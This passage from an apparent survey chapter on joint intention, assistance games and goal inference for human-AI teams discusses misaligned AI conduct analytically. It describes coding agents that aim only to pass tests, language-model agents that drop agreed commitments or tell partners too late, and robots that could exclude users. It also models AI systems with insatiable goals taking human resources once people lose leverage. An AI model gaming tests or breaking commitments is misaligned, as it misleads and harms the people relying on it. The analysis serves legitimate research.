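The "duty" is weaker than it sounds, because the definition mentions only beliefs and goals and so does not imply that Priya owes Leo anything in Gilbert's sense. It also sets no deadline, since ◇ means only "at some time". Priya could drive home, wait until next Thursday to ring Leo, and still satisfy every clause. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem for one agent, a household robot that puts off buying groceries until the last moment, meets a delay on the way and finds the shop closed. A useful convoy agreement would have to specify when each driver must report.

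Smith and Cohen explain how two agents can acquire a joint persistent goal by talking. A sincere request commits the requester, and a sincere acceptance completes the joint commitment. A refusal releases the requester. On this account, when a person asks a coding agent to stop the double charges and it agrees, the two have a joint persistent goal, provided the agent really has that goal. If it aims only to pass the tests, they don't have that joint goal, although the messages could be exactly the same. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers no way to recognise a genuine commitment.

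### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal does not specify how the team will reach the outcome. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, start from the plan instead. Their model, SharedPlans, revises one that Grosz had published with Candace Sidner in 1990. In the main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together.

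To have a collaborative plan, Kate and Dan need a mutual belief about at least part of a recipe, which in this theory means a set of smaller actions and the constraints on them. Each must intend that the dinner be made and that the other succeed with their part. They also need a plan for each part: Kate's for the appetiser, Dan's for the lasagne and a shared one for the dessert. Dan does not need to know how Kate makes her appetiser, but both must know how they will make the dessert.

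A plan is *full* when the agents have completely settled how they will carry it out, and *partial* otherwise. If Kate has decided on mushroom puffs but has not chosen a recipe, her own plan is partial, and so is the plan for the dinner. Most real plans start out partial, and a full plan can become partial again if, for example, the oven breaks. Grosz and Kraus say that much of the complexity of their formal definitions comes from allowing for partial plans.

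The model also separates two attitudes that everyday language runs together:

- Int.To(G, α, T_i, T_α, C_α) means that at time T_i, agent G intends to do action α at time T_α in context C_α. G must be the one who does α, must believe that it can, and must work out the means.
- Int.Th(G, prop, T_i, T_prop, C_prop) means that at time T_i, G intends that a proposition be true at time T_prop in context C_prop. The proposition can concern somebody else's action.

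Kate intends *to* make the appetiser, and Dan intends *that* she be able to make it. Both attitudes rule out conflicting intentions, so if Kate needs the only large pan at six, Dan should not plan to use it then. If Kate runs out of mushrooms while Dan is near a shop, his intention that she succeed can lead him to consider buying some. At first this is only a potential intention, which he weighs against his other plans before deciding whether to adopt it. His helpfulness comes entirely from his own attitudes and requires no attitude that belongs to the pair.

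Grosz and Kraus avoid positing a group mental state because it would apparently require engineers to design together any agents that might ever work together. But their account does not guarantee that a team member will help the others, since intending *that* something be so does not by itself require an agent to look for ways to bring it about.

Their model also covers contracting out. If Dan asks his son to chop the onions, the son contributes to the dinner without having to be a party to the plan for it. Someone who hands a repair to a coding agent could be contracting out in the same way, even if both the person and the agent call it teamwork.

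### Comparison with Bratman's conditions

| Bratman's condition | Joint persistent goal | SharedPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that we J | Each has the outcome as a persistent goal | Each intends that the group's action be done |
| Each intends this by way of the other's intention | Not required | Each intends that the others succeed in their parts |
| Each intends that subplans mesh | No plans in the definition | The group agrees on a recipe, and members avoid conflicts |
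| Each believes that the intentions will lead to success | Neither may believe that success is impossible | Each believes they can do what they intend to do |
| Each intention persists only if the other does | Each keeps the goal despite suspecting that the other has dropped it | Not among the main components |
| Common knowledge | Mutual belief about the goal and each other's commitment | Mutual belief about the recipe |
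| Mutual responsiveness | Each reports success, failure or a lapsed reason | Members extend and revise the plan together |

A joint persistent goal is closer to a shared goal than to a shared intention. The painter who insists on red and the painter who insists on blue could have a joint persistent goal that the house be painted, although Bratman denies that they share an intention to paint it. The definition does not restrict the means, so even the kidnapper with the car could have such a goal with his victim if both openly wanted to be in San Francisco.

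Levesque and colleagues define a *joint intention* more narrowly, as partners' joint persistent goal of having done an action together while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. Partners with a joint intention will not deliberately make each other's parts impossible. If one has difficulty, the other will want to repeat their own part so that the whole action succeeds.

The theories differ most over interdependence. In Bratman's account, Nora's intention to paint lapses if Tom's does. Leo, however, has to keep his goal when he merely suspects that Priya has dropped hers. Levesque and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that the project would collapse if each partner quit at the first doubt, much as two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma both do worse by defecting. Leo can reasonably persist because Priya is committed to telling him if he is wasting his time. But if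 he suspects that she would leave without telling him, they have no joint persistent goal.

SharedPlans come closer to Bratman's account, and Grosz and Kraus argue that agents who meet their specification will show the three features of shared cooperative activity. But in Bratman's account, a person who intends that we J is under direct pressure to find the means, including ways to help, whereas an intention *that* in SharedPlans can lead to such reasoning only indirectly. Unlike Bratman, Grosz and Kraus also require an agent to believe that it can succeed in whatever it intends to do, though they admit that this is too strong and would prefer to require a sufficiently high probability of success. Ludwig's desperate group, whose members expect to fail, could still have a joint persistent goal because they need only lack the belief that success is impossible.

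### The cost of mutual belief

Levesque and colleagues wrote a specification and left its use in computer systems to others. Milind Tambe's STEAM, from 1997, is a working model of teamwork based on it. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe 2011, first published in 2002) explains that STEAM adds a choice about which messages are worth sending. If Leo has not heard the news, he will lose two hours, and Priya can tell him in a one-minute call. If there is a 5 per cent chance that he has not heard, her silence would lose him six minutes on average, so she should ring. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the average loss is 36 seconds, so she should not. Under the original theory, she would make sure of mutual belief in both cases.

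Pynadath and Tambe object that joint intention theory requires team members to reach mutual belief but ignores the overhead of doing so. They propose a model for calculating this overhead, ⟨S, A, Σ, P, Ω, O, B, R⟩. S is the set of world states, A the agents' actions and Σ their messages. P gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Ω contains the agents' possible observations, O the probabilities of those observations, and B the agents' possible beliefs. R is one reward shared by the team, which also accounts for the overhead of messages.

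A team in this model is a set of agents who want the same thing and have no private goals. Joint commitments and mutual beliefs are only means of earning more reward, so researchers can test whether they increase it. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to communicate too much across a significant range of settings. They also derived a method that earns more reward than STEAM but takes more computation.

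Finding the best strategy for a team is provably NEXP-complete in general if its members cannot communicate. If sending messages carries no penalty, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier but still intractable for large cases. Communication can therefore make planning easier as well as inform partners.

The model makes two generous assumptions. Every member knows the common reward from the start, whereas in an assistance game only the person knows it. Messages also arrive instantly and without error, so a single message is enough to create common knowledge.

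Real messages can get lost. If Priya texts Leo from a valley with poor reception, she cannot be sure he has read the text until he replies, he cannot be sure his reply has arrived until she answers it, and so on. Two generals who depend on unreliable messengers face the same regress in the coordinated attack problem, and no finite number of messages gives them common knowledge. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. A better defence is that mutual belief does not require certainty. Priya and Leo can both take it for granted that a text followed by a reply has got through, and Bratman asks only that attitudes be largely out in the open. The possibility of lost messages is therefore a sound objection to requiring strict common knowledge. If only mutual belief is required, it shows mainly that agents must sometimes take a risk.

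### Coordination through a shared objective

Agents can avoid these difficulties by coordinating without beliefs about their partners. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes language models that edit a shared document, such as a timetable of meetings, without messaging one another. A formula gives each part of the timetable a "pressure" based on its faults, such as a double booking. Any agent can propose a change to a part under high pressure. The system accepts only changes that reduce the pressure and, when proposals conflict, takes the best one. Older improvements count for less over time, so the agents do not settle too early on a mediocre timetable.

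This method solved 48.5 per cent of the scheduling problems, compared with 11.1 per cent for agents that coordinated by conversation and 1.5 per cent for agents under a manager, in 270 trials of each method. Rodriguez also proves that the process converges when local reductions in pressure also reduce the overall pressure. However, the results do not isolate the effect of doing without intentions. Rodriguez attributes part of the advantage over conversation to an objective measure for choosing between proposals, which the conversational systems lacked.

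In Butterfill's terms, these agents have at least a collective goal. The timetable coordinates their actions much as the rope and pulleys coordinated Thomas and Illaria. Rodriguez acknowledges that the agents can no longer discuss why they act or what their teammates are committed to. They also no longer have a duty to inform their teammates. If someone cancels the event that the meetings were for, the agents will keep improving the timetable until someone changes the formula.

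The method works best when faults are measurable and fixing one rarely causes another elsewhere. Suppose the formula for the payment program counted failing tests. It would show no pressure once the program waited ten seconds, but a bank that took twelve seconds would still cause a double charge. Agents can follow the formula without knowing one another's intentions, but whoever writes it has to know the goal.

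### Where language models' joint plans break down

*When Plans Collide*, a 2026 conference paper, uses Bratman's theory to study pairs of language models that have to talk to each other. It divides joint planning into three stages. In *mutual responsiveness*, the agents learn what they need to know about each other. In *joint plan formation*, they commit to one plan instead of two parallel ones. In *subplan execution*, each acts on that plan. The first stage is narrower than Bratman's condition of the same name, which also covers how people adjust to each other while acting. The paper reports failures at every stage, with agents disclosing too little, settling on uninformed proposals and abandoning agreed plans.

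A companion paper, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), gives detailed results for a game of this kind, in which two agents buy materials from a common stock. In one version the stock holds 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has a budget of 18 and three private projects, which need different materials and earn different numbers of points. Each agent can send up to five messages before both buy at the same time. If their combined requests for any material exceed the stock, both get nothing. A game lasts four rounds, and each agent is told to maximise its own total reward.

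The researchers varied how much the two agents' interests conflicted, whether an agent met the same partner each round, and whether the projects changed. They ran 720 games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing. Each model had already solved every scenario alone when it could see both sets of projects, so difficult arithmetic did not cause the failures in the game.

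When the agents' interests conflicted most, pairs that could exchange messages earned 63.2 per cent of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18.0 per cent for pairs that could not. But even when the agents' best outcomes were fully compatible, pairs of the same model found a jointly optimal allocation in only 70.2 per cent of rounds. In 15.7 per cent of rounds across all the games, the agents asked for too much and earned nothing.

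To find out how much of this came from missing information, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects in 120 further games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The results fit the three stages well:

| Measure | Stage it bears on | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hold incompatible pictures of the task | Mutual responsiveness | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Agents repeat an allocation they could have improved | Joint plan formation | 23.1% | 46.7% |
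| An agent drops a public commitment | Subplan execution | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Demand exceeds supply | Overall result | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Allocation is jointly optimal | Overall result | 52.9% | 50.0% |

Full information nearly eliminated the misunderstandings but did not produce better joint plans. The agents settled on a plan early and kept it even when they could have improved it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives an example of the same gap in bargaining over a car, where two offers make sense individually but work against each other. The buyer offers a concession on the down payment to raise the trade-in allowance to $7,000, and the seller then offers accessories to bring it back to $5,000.

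Equal splits were another obstacle to planning. In 12.5 per cent of rounds in the main study, both agents asked for the same amount of a material, and nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal results. An equal split often wastes material when the projects have different needs, even though it sounds fair.

The failures at the last stage bear most directly on joint commitment. In one round, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and asked for those amounts. The first agent then worked out that it could complete its best project twice with 10 wood, so it asked for 2 stone and 10 wood. Together they had asked for 12 wood, so both got nothing. The first agent's private reasoning included roughly how much stone the partner would take, but not the partner's 2 wood.

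In another game, an agent offered to take 6 stone and leave 4. After its partner had accepted and submitted a purchase, the agent announced that it would take all 10. This shows why a duty to inform needs a deadline, since the agent did inform its partner, but too late for the partner to change anything.

Yao and colleagues report dropped commitments in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and 41.7 per cent of rounds in which demand exceeded supply. These figures probably overstate how often agents broke actual agreements, because the language model that applied the labels was instructed to count one-sided statements such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as commitments. In a check of 40 rounds, its labels for dropped commitments matched human labels moderately well, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

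The exact rates may also soon be out of date. Yao and colleagues did not test flagship models, and more capable models have appeared since. In supplementary games with fully compatible interests, the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the joint optimum in 79.2 per cent of rounds when paired with itself, against 43.8 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Flash, though the two models differ in product line as well as generation.

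Above all, the agents' instructions gave them no shared goal. Each agent was supposed to maximise its own reward, and the joint optimum was the researchers' standard. An agent that dropped a plan for a more profitable one may have been following its instructions, though not very well, since asking for too much left it with nothing. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated failures of communication from rational defection. The study is therefore good evidence that these models can agree on a plan without treating it as a constraint on what they do next. It does not show whether they would keep to the plan if both were working for the same outcome. A study of coding agents working in teams, which Yao and colleagues cite, is closer to that case. It also found broken commitments, and pairs performed 30 per cent worse than agents working alone.

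## Assistance games and goal inference

Joint persistent goals and SharedPlans model partners who already know what outcome they are pursuing. When a person works with a machine, often only the person knows the intended outcome, and they may not have fully stated it. An assistance game models this situation by giving the person and the machine the same reward, but the machine has to learn what earns that reward from the person's actions and words.

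### One reward, known to one player

The standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to avoid a flaw in robots that simply copy people's goals. A robot that watches someone every morning could learn that people want coffee, but nobody needs a robot that wants coffee for itself. It should aim at the person's getting coffee. Their game has these parts, where H stands for the human and R for the robot:

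- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions available to the human and the robot.
- *T*, the probability that a pair of actions leads from one state to another.
- Θ, the possible reward parameters. One of these, θ, describes what the person wants, and only the person observes it.
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- *P*₀, the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it, so it gives the robot its prior belief about θ.
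- γ, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a pair of policies, which are rules for choosing actions based on what a player has seen so far. The best pair earns the highest expected total reward. Finding a team's best strategy is intractable in general, but here θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to an easier planning problem with a single decision-maker, although large games are still too hard to solve exactly. They also prove that the robot can play its part in a best pair by tracking only the current state and its own probabilities for θ.

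### Inverse planning in a kitchen

Planning starts from a goal and works out actions. Inverse planning starts from someone's actions and works out the goal, which requires a model of how likely each action is under each goal. A common model assumes that people tend to choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. If *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ) is the value of action *a* to someone with goal θ, then

P(*a* | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ))

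When β is 0 the person acts at random, and when β is very large the person almost always picks a best action. Bayes' rule then turns each observed action into a new belief about the goal:

P(θ | *a*, *s*) ∝ P(*a* | *s*, θ) P(θ)

Suppose a kitchen robot thinks its user is making salad with probability *p* = 0.6 and soup with probability 0.4. Helping with the right dish has a utility of 10, helping with the wrong one has a utility of −5, and asking first subtracts 1. Helping with salad without asking then has an expected utility of 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5, which is 4 when *p* is 0.6. Asking first has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9 if the user answers truthfully, so the robot should ask. It should help with salad without asking only if 15*p* − 5 is greater than 9, which requires *p* to exceed 14/15, or about 0.933.

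Now suppose that each action the robot sees, such as the user taking out a cucumber, is three times as likely when the user is making salad as when the user is making soup. Each action then multiplies the odds of salad over soup by three.

| Actions seen | Odds of salad | Probability of salad | Value of helping with salad | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.600 | 4.00 | 9 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.818 | 7.27 | 9 |
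| 2 | 13.5 | 0.931 | 8.97 | 9 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.976 | 9.64 | 9 |

After two actions, asking is still very slightly better, and after three the robot should start on the salad. The calculation assumes that each action is independent evidence, but if the user takes out a lettuce and then washes it, the washing adds little. The calculation also ignores the time that passes while the robot watches, and by the third action the user may have half finished. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same problem in a simulated building task, where a helper has to infer the goal early enough to be useful without committing to a wrong guess.

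### Acting so as to be understood

Some actions fit several goals equally well. Suppose that soup has one sensible first step, chopping carrots, while salad has two equally good ones, chopping carrots or washing lettuce. A robot that models its user as working alone expects a soup-maker always to start with carrots and a salad-maker to do so half the time. If the robot initially gives soup a probability of 0.4 and salad 0.6, seeing the user chop carrots raises the probability of soup to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 0.57. The result would be no higher if the robot assumed that the user was more rational.

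Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this limit an inference ceiling and show that it can leave a person unable to correct a robot. If the kitchen robot had started with a probability of only 0.3 for soup, the carrots would have raised it to 0.46. A robot that couldn't ask would then help with salad, even though the user had done the one thing someone making soup would do. In the paper's example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. If the robot starts with a probability below one third for the shape the person wants, nothing the person does in the next move can stop it from building the other.

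The ceiling disappears when each player takes the other into account. A salad-maker who knows that the robot is watching will start with the lettuce, because carrots could also be for soup. A robot that expects this can infer soup when the person starts with carrots. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a restricted class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal pair of strategies.

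The risk is that the user isn't trying to communicate anything. Someone making salad who absent-mindedly starts with the carrots will get help with soup. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised this worry, and reply that this kind of robot at least responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. That is a good answer when people can see what the robot is doing and have time to change course.

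### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player in a version of the video game Minecraft builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold any of ten kinds of block, including air. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each block that either correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

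An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, failed at this because it had to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. That search relies on a model of what the opponent may do and a rule for what counts as winning, but an assistant isn't given its user's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with four outputs. Two predict the kind of block at each position in the finished house and the person's next action. The other two suggest promising actions for the assistant and estimate future reward. The search uses all four to compare possible sequences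 of actions.

Training took far more games than people could play, so the researchers also needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, trained a network to imitate the players, and added search so that it built at about human speed. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training resembled the early stages of chatbot training. The results below come from games with the simulated person.

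| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then each built a house alone and with three assistants, in random order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of its behaviours look like teamwork. For example, when it built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

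The study shows that a machine can give useful help towards a goal nobody has told it, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. Laidlaw and colleagues found the usual way of training chatbots, which relies on human ratings, hard to apply in full to their game, so the study does not show that assistance games work better. The game also supplied an exact score for every block during training, which few real tasks do.

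For coding, they suggest representing the goal as a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to look for faults that the user hasn't noticed. It might have repaired the payment program properly if one of the hidden tests had simulated a bank that takes twelve seconds to reply. But if none of the sets of tests in Θ covered slow replies, the assistant could not learn that the user cared about them, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

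### Goals in ordinary language

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works without a fixed list of goals. In one example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and mentions that it must be dairy-free only after the agent asks a question. The agent uses a language model to propose goals in ordinary words, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest as the conversation continues. The user's goals are filled in gradually, much like the partial plans in Bratman's theory. In shopping, household and coding tasks, this agent matched users' intentions better than agents that kept no explicit record of goals. However, the users were simulated, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method finds the best policy.

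The calculation in the kitchen example also applies to conversations. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that asks a question only if the expected benefit of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds that of acting at once. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer in each case and estimates how much better the agent would then do. On simulated household cooking tasks, the agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences. An agent that other researchers had trained specifically to ask for clarification satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

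The agent also takes into account that users may correct it later. Suppose that a wrong start in the kitchen lowers the robot's reward by only 2, and that the user then points out the mistake with no further loss, so the robot still earns its 10 for helping and ends with 8. Helping with salad at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than asking. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their agent asked less when users could correct it afterwards, as it should.

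Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. Above low reasoning effort, they asked very few clarifying questions and seemed to use the extra effort to improve the answer instead of checking what the user meant. The study included no flagship models, and its users were simulated too, so these findings may not hold for the strongest agents or for real people.

### Telling people what the agent has inferred

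An agent that infers a person's goal can also show the person its guess, which might help them work together. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this with 313 people recruited online, 279 of whom were included in the analysis. Each person played a worker who had to walk to a specific numbered station. An AI "fetcher" had to guess the station from the worker's movements, collect the matching tool and bring it there. The fewer steps they took, the better their score.

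The fetcher used a simple form of inverse planning. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the rest. It committed to a station once that station's probability passed 0.95. One group of players never saw the fetcher's guesses. A second group always saw which stations it still considered possible, and a third could see this by pressing a button.

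The display did not measurably affect performance. The three groups took about the same number of steps (F = 0.036, p = 0.965) and about the same time (F = 0.075, p = 0.928). Chance alone would usually produce larger differences than these. The groups' ratings of mental workload did not differ significantly either (p = 0.235).

Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sharing the agent's beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration. The evidence for this is weaker than for the result on performance. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11), so the conclusion depends on players' written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and a researcher checked. The fetcher confused 36 per cent of players who saw none of its guesses, by their own account, while 49 per cent of those who always saw the guesses described trying to influence it.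 But 45 per cent of the players with the button complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive.

One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the display did not change how the fetcher worked. Players could gain from it only by choosing a path that revealed their goal sooner, and they could already learn to do that by watching where the fetcher went. A coding agent's wrong guess about the goal can be much harder to notice than the fetcher's. If the agent in the payment case had reported that it took the goal to be passing the tests, the person could have corrected it before any customer paid twice.

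### Is an identical reward a shared goal?

In an assistance game, the person and the machine succeed or fail together. Rosa and Karim also do as strangers, but her success is selling bread and his is selling cheese. The kitchen robot's success is the user's success, so there is only one end. The robot can pursue that end before it knows which dish the user wants, as a guest can help with a dinner without having seen the menu. Its goal is then "whatever dish the user wants", and it acquires the more specific goal of making salad only when it correctly infers that the user wants salad.

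A single end does not make the activity joint, because nothing in the definition requires either player to intend that *they* make the salad. If the reward depends only on the finished dish, a robot that can make it alone gets the same reward if it shuts the user out of the kitchen. The plan of Bratman's kidnapper had the same defect, since it did not depend on the other person's intention. Laidlaw and colleagues point out a similar danger in a shortcut they tried. An assistant rewarded only for its own actions could gain by stopping the person from building. Rewarding both players for everything removes that incentive, but it does not by itself give the assistant a reason to include the person.

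An identical reward doesn't determine which plan the players follow either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of policies as what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly in advance, and they set aside cases with several equally good pairs. Suppose one player should wash the lettuce while the other makes the dressing, and it doesn't matter who does which. If both go to the sink, they get in each other's way even though they want the same thing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls coordination "a fundamental challenge" even with a common reward, because the players have no shared language at the start. The reward also doesn't commit the robot to a plan once it has one. If the lettuce runs out, the robot will tell the user only if doing so raises the expected reward, whereas partners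 with a joint persistent goal must tell each other.

Finally, the machine has no say in what the goal is. Nora and Tom can bargain over red and blue because each has a preference that counts. In an assistance game, only the person's preferences, θ, count. The model is designed this way to produce machines that serve human goals. This doesn't rule out a shared goal, since a volunteer can share the goal of a campaign that other people designed. But it leaves the machine with nothing to bargain for, and bargaining is part of what a shared intention is supposed to make possible. When the machine works for several people, there is room for bargaining again, but only among the people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs, which can give them a reason to mislead it. If Nora and Tom had such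 a robot, Tom might exaggerate how much he likes blue.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the missing elements may emerge when both players play well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot that has been watching makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If only the person's own items counted, the person should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that the person much prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The person teaches and the robot learns without being told to, because they have the same reward.

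Plans can also emerge during joint activity. After watching a player outline a foundation, AssistanceZero's assistant dug it out. It also finished a roof while the player worked on another part of the house. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that two players who repeat an assistance game many times can learn to coordinate. Their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

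However, the two algorithms in this proof differ in a way that weakens the reply. The person's algorithm repeatedly works out policies for both players and carries out the person's half. The assistant's algorithm only adjusts its responses to the actions it observes and the rewards it receives, as it could in any changing environment. The two end up acting according to a plan for both of them, but only the person's algorithm contains that plan. Real people may not follow such an algorithm, and if they don't, the guarantee no longer applies.

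The reply also gives the machine a reason to work with the person only while doing so increases the reward. If the robot could make a better salad alone, it would lose that reason unless the user also valued cooking together. Nora, by contrast, intends that she and Tom paint the house, so she would still have a reason to keep him involved even if she could paint faster without him. And the machine cannot gain a say in the goal by playing well, because the players cannot change the reward that defines good play.

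Having the same reward can nevertheless bring the players close to a shared goal in Butterfill's sense. Each acts to bring about the same outcome. If the machine's predictions count as expectations, each can also expect the other to do so and the outcome to result from both their efforts. But the reward does not give them a shared intention of Bratman's kind.

### When the rewards only partly agree

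So far the machine's reward has been exactly the person's. Suppose instead that the kitchen robot also has a goal of its own and earns *g* points whenever anyone makes soup. It gives weight α to the user's payoff and 1 − α to its own goal. The robot knows the user wants salad. Salad is worth 10α to the robot and soup is worth (1 − α)*g* − 5α, so it will help with salad only if α is greater than *g* / (*g* + 15). That threshold is 0.25 when *g* is 5 and 0.9 when *g* is 135. A robot with a weight of 0.5 will still help with salad as long as *g* is below 15, so good behaviour when the robot has little to gain from acting otherwise is weak evidence that its goal is the user's.

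Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the same kind of weighted average to model relations between humanity and AI systems as a whole. The two populations divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI's payoff is

*u*ᴬ = (1 − α)*G* + α*u*ᴴ

where *G* is the output of the AI's own goal and *u*ᴴ is the human payoff. When α is 1, the payoffs are identical, as in an assistance game. When α is 0, the AI leaves people resources only because it needs something from them or because they could impose costs on it. Mohseni calls the relationship mutualistic if both sides are better off than they would be without each other.

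With α at 0, humans and AI are like Rosa and Karim as strangers, who depend on each other without sharing a goal. People can then be better off than before AI only while they have enough leverage. What they contribute to the AI's output and the costs they could impose on it must together be worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Once the AI no longer depends on people and they cannot impose costs on it, mutualism requires at least

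α = κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

Here κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, *x* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before, and *b* is their payoff before AI, which Mohseni sets at about 0.63. If *x* is 0.1, the minimum is 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. Mohseni warns that the exact figures depend on the units used to measure payoffs, but the minimum rises towards 1 as κ grows.

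This result depends on the assumption that the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's. If people became more productive with their resources as fast as the AI did, the required weight could stay well below 1. An AI that needed nothing from people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing, but replies that an AI with insatiable goals would want their land, energy and materials.

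## Design frameworks for stating, negotiating and updating team goals

In an assistance game, the machine has to work out what the person wants. People who work together can also tell each other what they want, argue about it and write it down. Researchers have proposed several ways for AI agents to do this with people, ranging from an agreement about how a team may change its goals to a written record that people and agents both consult.

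### The basic compact

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues study relay races, road traffic and the coaching of school football teams to find out what coordination requires. They conclude that it rests on a *basic compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to take part and to do the extra work that coordination involves. Each party agrees to act predictably, to repair misunderstandings, and to tell the others before dropping out, a duty Klein and colleagues illustrate with Cohen and Levesque's convoy. The parties have to keep renewing the compact, which can weaken, for example, when a team is spread across several countries.

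The compact also commits the parties to align their goals to some degree. This usually means giving up a short-term goal for a longer-term one, as when the leader of a convoy stops overtaking so that the car behind can keep up. The longer-term goal may be shared, as in a relay team, or individual, as when each driver on a motorway wants to get home safely. Klein and colleagues therefore reject definitions of coordination that require a common goal.

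This seems to contradict the argument that joint activity needs a shared goal, but part of their account supports that argument. Their first criterion for joint activity is that the parties intend to produce something together that none could produce alone. Relay runners meet this criterion and motorists hardly do, although both keep the compact. The Stranger on Fifth Avenue could keep it too, by walking predictably and signalling before he turns. The compact therefore describes what people need to coordinate, and something else must distinguish the two friends from the Stranger.

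Coordination also needs *common ground*, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, including what they know of each other's goals. Klein and colleagues describe how parties often lose it. Gary had given a presentation, and his colleague Dave agreed to repeat it in Vienna. Gary asked his assistant Veronica to send Dave the presentation, and she sent the slides, not knowing that Gary also meant a separate file of exercises. Dave had never heard of the exercises, so he didn't ask for them, and Gary took his silence to mean that he had everything.

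One remedy would be for Veronica to report back what she had sent. Klein and colleagues doubt this would work in general, because she had no reason to think anything was missing. They think Gary should have explained the purpose of his request, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna. Veronica could then have worked out that Dave needed the exercises. The case is a good argument for telling a colleague, or an agent, the goal as well as the task.

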